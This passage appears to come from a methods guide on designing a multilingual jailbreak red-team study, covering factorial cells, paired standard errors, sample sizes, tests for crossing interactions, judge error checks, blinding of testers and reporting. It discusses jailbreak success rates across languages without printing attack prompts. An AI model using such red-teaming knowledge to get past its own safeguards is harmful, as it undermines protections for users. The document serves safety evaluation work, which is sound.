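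The red team could cover every pair of values by testing nine of its 18 cells. It would test each language once at each model size, with either a plain or a jailbroken request. This might reveal a failure, but the team couldn't compare plain and jailbroken requests in the same language at the same model size.

Covering arrays can also miss failures, even when they cover every pair. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) altered images and questions in 400 combinations and tested whether four models still answered correctly. Three of the models failed under at least one combination on 21–29% of the questions they had answered correctly under each alteration on its own. For the two Qwen models, arrays of 25 combinations that covered all pairs found only 53–57% of these questions. Trying combinations in an order learned from other models' failures found about 80% with the same number of tests. The failures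 were ordinary errors, not safety failures.

The design has only 18 cells, so the red team should run them all. If it can't, it could drop Turkish and keep 12 fully crossed cells. It could then no longer see a peak at Turkish, the medium-resource language, but it could still detect a crossing between English and Swahili.

### Comparing each request with itself

The team uses the same 400 harmful requests in every cell, for a total of 7,200 responses. Some requests are more likely to succeed than others in any language, and comparing each request with itself across cells removes much of that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to two languages.

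Suppose b of the n requests succeed only in Swahili and c succeed only in English. Then

gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose 80 of 400 requests succeed in Swahili (20%) and 40 succeed in English (10%). If 30 succeed in both languages, then 50 succeed only in Swahili (b) and 10 only in English (c). The standard error of the difference is 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if the team treated the two sets of responses as unrelated. Without pairing, the team would need about 710 requests per language for the same precision.

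The team should use two-sided tests, which can detect a gap in either direction. A one-sided test of the expected gradient can detect only a higher rate in Swahili. If English were 10 points riskier, the test would give a p-value close to 1, and the team would report no significant evidence for the gradient, just as it would if the languages were equally risky. A two-sided test needs about 27% more requests to have the same chance of detecting a real gap in the expected direction.

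### How many requests the test needs

For two conditions with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent requests needed in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. For rates of 10% and 20%, n is 196. An interaction is the difference between two gaps, so sampling error in both affects it. Detecting an interaction as large as the original gap takes about twice as many requests per cell, and four times as many in total because there are four cells instead of two.

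The table gives approximate numbers for 80% power without pairing. In the last row, both gaps must be statistically significant and point in opposite directions:

| What happens to the language gap | Plain: English, Swahili | Jailbreak: English, Swahili | Requests per cell | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on plain requests only | 10%, 20% | – | 200 | 400 |
| Disappears under jailbreak | 10%, 20% | 15%, 15% | 400 | 1,600 |
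| Disappears, with higher jailbreak rates | 10%, 20% | 55%, 55% | 585 | 2,340 |
| Halves under jailbreak | 10%, 20% | 12.5%, 17.5% | 1,580 | 6,320 |
| Reverses under jailbreak | 10%, 20% | 60%, 50% | 400 | 1,600 |

The third row needs more requests than the second because success rates near 50% vary more by chance. A reversal takes fewer requests to detect than a halving because the gap changes by 20 points instead of 5. If both gaps were equally hard to detect, detecting both with 80% power would take about 31% more requests per cell than detecting one. This fits the 30–50% that the research-methods blog Data Colada gives for effects that reverse.

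Studies planned around a single gap are usually too small to detect interactions. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004) found that a medical trial with 80% power to detect a treatment's overall effect had 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size. For an interaction half as large, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) puts the power at about 10%. When such a study finds a significant interaction, its estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

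### From an interaction to a crossing

A significant interaction shows that the language gap differs between plain and jailbroken requests, but not that it reverses. Suppose that in 400 requests per cell, the plain rates are 10% in English and 20% in Swahili, and the jailbreak rates are 60% and 57%. The gap changes by 13 points, which is significant (p = 0.002). But the 3-point difference under jailbreak could easily be due to chance, so the gap may have disappeared rather than reversed.

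Another common mistake is to test each gap separately and infer an interaction when only one is significant. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* explains that a non-significant result in one group of patients doesn't show that a treatment has no effect there. Brookes and colleagues found a significant effect in only one of two groups in 7% to 64% of their simulated trials, depending on the trial's characteristics.

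Gail and Simon (1985), in *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets*, developed a test for crossings. For each condition, the team divides the measured gap d by its standard error s and squares the result. It then adds up the results separately for positive and negative gaps:

Q⁺ = Σ (d/s)² over conditions where d > 0

Q⁻ = Σ (d/s)² over conditions where d < 0

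The test statistic Q is the smaller of the two sums, so it is large only if there is strong evidence for gaps in both directions. With two conditions, the p-value is half the probability that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds Q, and the result is significant at the 5% level when Q is above 2.71. This requires the two gaps to have opposite signs and each to be more than 1.645 standard errors from zero.

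In the example with jailbreak rates of 60% and 57%, the p-value is 0.19. If the Swahili rate under jailbreak were 50% instead of 57%, the gaps would be +10 and −10 points, with unpaired standard errors of 2.5 and 3.5. Q⁺ would be 16 and Q⁻ about 8.2, so p would be 0.002, which is good evidence of a crossing. Held's *gailSimon* function for the statistics program R does this calculation from the gaps and standard errors alone.

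The test assumes that the gaps come from independent data, which isn't true when the team uses the same requests for plain and jailbroken prompts. With two conditions, the team can instead require both gaps to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The chance of a false crossing is then at most 5%, however strongly the gaps are correlated.

The test also misses many real crossings. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes it as biased and not very powerful. If both true gaps are close to zero, it gives a significant result only about 0.5% of the time, even if the gaps have opposite signs. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that an ordering is stable.

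The choice of scale can create or remove an interaction, as *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* warns for medical trials. Suppose the rate rises from 10% in English to 20% in Swahili on plain requests, and from 50% to 69% under jailbreak. The gap nearly doubles in percentage points, from 10 to 19, but stays almost the same on the log-odds scale because the odds rise about 2.25-fold both times. If the jailbreak instead pushed the English rate above the Swahili rate, the reversal would appear on both scales, because a higher rate always means higher log-odds.

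Percentage points are better for describing how many more harmful answers a model gives. Log-odds are better for comparing a jailbreak's effect on models with very different rates of harmful answers to plain prompts, as in Pal's study, but they are undefined at 0% and 100%. The team should choose one scale for its main interaction test in advance and publish the rate in every cell, so that readers can calculate the result on the other scale.

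### Multiple comparisons and related requests

The 18 cells allow 18 tests for a crossing. Nine test whether two languages change order between the two prompt types at each model size, and nine test whether two model sizes change order between the prompt types in each language. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm and all 18 were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 60%.

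The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 18 tests, the threshold for each would be 0.28%, and detecting a given gap would take nearly twice as many requests. The team can limit this increase by preregistering three main tests for a crossing between English and Swahili, one at each model size. The threshold for each is then 1.67%, and the team can report the other comparisons as exploratory.

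With 400 requests per cell, this correction lowers the power to detect the reversal in the table from 80% to about 64%. Pairing raises it to about 93% if success in English and Swahili is as strongly correlated as in the earlier paired example.

Responses to variants of one request are not independent evidence. If the team wrote each of 100 requests in four ways, it would have 400 responses per cell but only 100 independent requests. Miller measured the effect on standard errors using a mathematics test with 250 questions, each asked in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but allowing for the repeated questions gave 1.62. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumed independence.

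One remedy is to resample whole requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) draws 400 requests at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the responses to each request together. It then recalculates the language gaps, repeating the process thousands of times to see how much the gaps vary. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles paired comparisons, clustered errors and corrections for multiple tests.

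The choice of languages and jailbreaks limits how far the results apply. With one language per resource level, the team can compare English with Swahili but can't tell whether resource level caused any difference between them. Three languages per level would help but increase the design to 54 cells and 21,600 responses. The team should also use several published jailbreaks, assign them to requests at random, and use the same pairings in every language and model.

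### Controls

Native speakers should check every translation before the test. Zhang and colleagues found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations they checked. If every faulty translation made an attack fail, a true success rate of 60% would be measured as about 53%, which could account for most of a 10-point reversal. When a translation can't be repaired, the team should drop the request from all three languages so that every language is tested on the same requests.

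Each response needs exactly one of four labels: refusal, compliance, comprehension failure or harmless answer. The fourth label is for coherent, relevant replies that are neither refusals nor successful attacks. Pal scored incoherence separately from attack success, and the two rates added up to 101.9% for the smallest Qwen model, so the judge must have counted some incoherent replies as successful attacks.

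The team must check the judge's error rates separately in each condition, because errors that differ between languages can reverse an ordering. Labelling 100 successes and 100 failures in each of the 12 English and Swahili cells would take 2,400 human labels. A cell with a 10% success rate contains about 40 successes, so the team would need extra responses from that cell.

Every cell should have the same number of attempts, and so should the resampled plain requests that serve as a baseline for the jailbreaks. The team should run all three models with the same numerical precision, system prompt and decoding settings. Pal recommends fixing the provider of any hosted model, repeating hosted runs at least three times and recording the dates, because companies change and retire models. If the 70B model has to run on a hosted service, running the 8B model both locally and on that service would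 show how much hosting affects the results.

The same setting can have different effects across test conditions. Language models often need more tokens to write the same text in a low-resource language than in English, so a token limit that leaves room for a full answer in English could cut off the same answer in Swahili. The limit should be high enough that it rarely cuts off an answer in any language.

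Pal suggests turning off random word choice for every model. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more between questions. It is better to keep the setting that users will encounter and average several responses to each request. In Miller's example with 198 questions, averaging ten responses instead of using one reduced the smallest difference the test could reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlike best-of-K scoring, averaging still measures the rate for a single response.

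Two further checks test the whole procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and positive controls, which are cases with a known difference. The red team could run the plain English cell twice to confirm that it finds no gap, then test a model with a known weakness to confirm that it can detect one.

### Keeping testers blind to the condition

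People who expect one condition to be weaker may attack it harder or judge its answers more severely. Zaremba and colleagues guarded against uneven effort when they had forty human red-teamers attack OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of reasoning compute. They hid the level from the red-teamers, randomised the order and rotated red-teamers between batches so that each level was attacked with a variety of tactics.

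The testers first found 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers checked these prompts for diversity and severity, then tried each one at the other four levels, which gave 80 transferred prompts per level:

| Compute level | Transferred prompts that succeeded | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (1) | 36% | 11.0 |
| Level 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| Level 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
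| Level 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest (5) | 19% | 22.6 |

The lowest level was the easiest to attack by both measures, but the evidence for an ordering among the other levels is weaker. Levels 2 to 4 took similar numbers of attempts, and levels 3 to 5 had almost the same transfer rates. With only 20 successes per level, even the difference between 11.0 and 22.6 attempts is only slightly larger than chance would readily explain, assuming every attempt at a given level was equally likely to succeed.

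The transfer test may also exaggerate the gradient. The prompts tried at level 1 included 20 that had worked at level 5, while those tried at level 5 included 20 that had worked at level 1. If it takes a stronger attack to succeed at level 5, level 1 was tested with a somewhat stronger set of prompts. Blinding can't correct this imbalance. Testers might also have guessed the compute level from how long the model took to reply, unless the interface hid the delay.

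The red team in this example can hide model size from everyone who writes attacks or labels responses. It can't hide the language from people who have to read it, but it can show labelers the original request without the jailbreak, so they don't know which prompt type produced the response. It should also run the cells in random order, so a change in a hosted model during the test doesn't affect only one language.

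### Reporting the result

A report should give readers enough detail to check the ordering themselves:

- The success rate in every cell, with its confidence interval, the number of independent requests and the number of responses.
- The rates of refusal, comprehension failure and harmless answers in every cell.
- The language gap for each model size and prompt type, the interaction between language and prompt type, and the result of the crossing test.
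- The main tests chosen in advance, the number of other comparisons and the correction used.
- The judge's error rates by condition, with results before and after correction.
- The number of attempts per request, the decoding settings, the model versions and the test dates.
- How the team checked translations, and what it hid from testers and labellers.

### After a surprising result

If the team finds an unexpected reversal, it can start by having a second judge score the existing responses and, ideally, having native speakers read a sample from each cell. This may show that the reversal came from scoring. The team can also rerun some of the successful and failed attacks to check how stable the outcomes are. When Wan and Wang reran their archived failures, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passes changed.

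The next step is to repeat the test using only new requests. If a gap was barely significant and its true size equals the measured one, a second test of the same size has a 50% chance of reaching significance again. The team would need about twice as many requests for an 80% chance. It would need even more if the first estimate was too high, which is likely when a result attracted attention because it was large.

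Finally, the team should test another model family with the same requests, jailbreaks and judge. If the reversal appears again, it is more likely to be a general effect of the jailbreaks or languages. If it appears only in the original family, it may still be real, but the team should report it as a finding about that family and look for a cause in how its developer trained the models.
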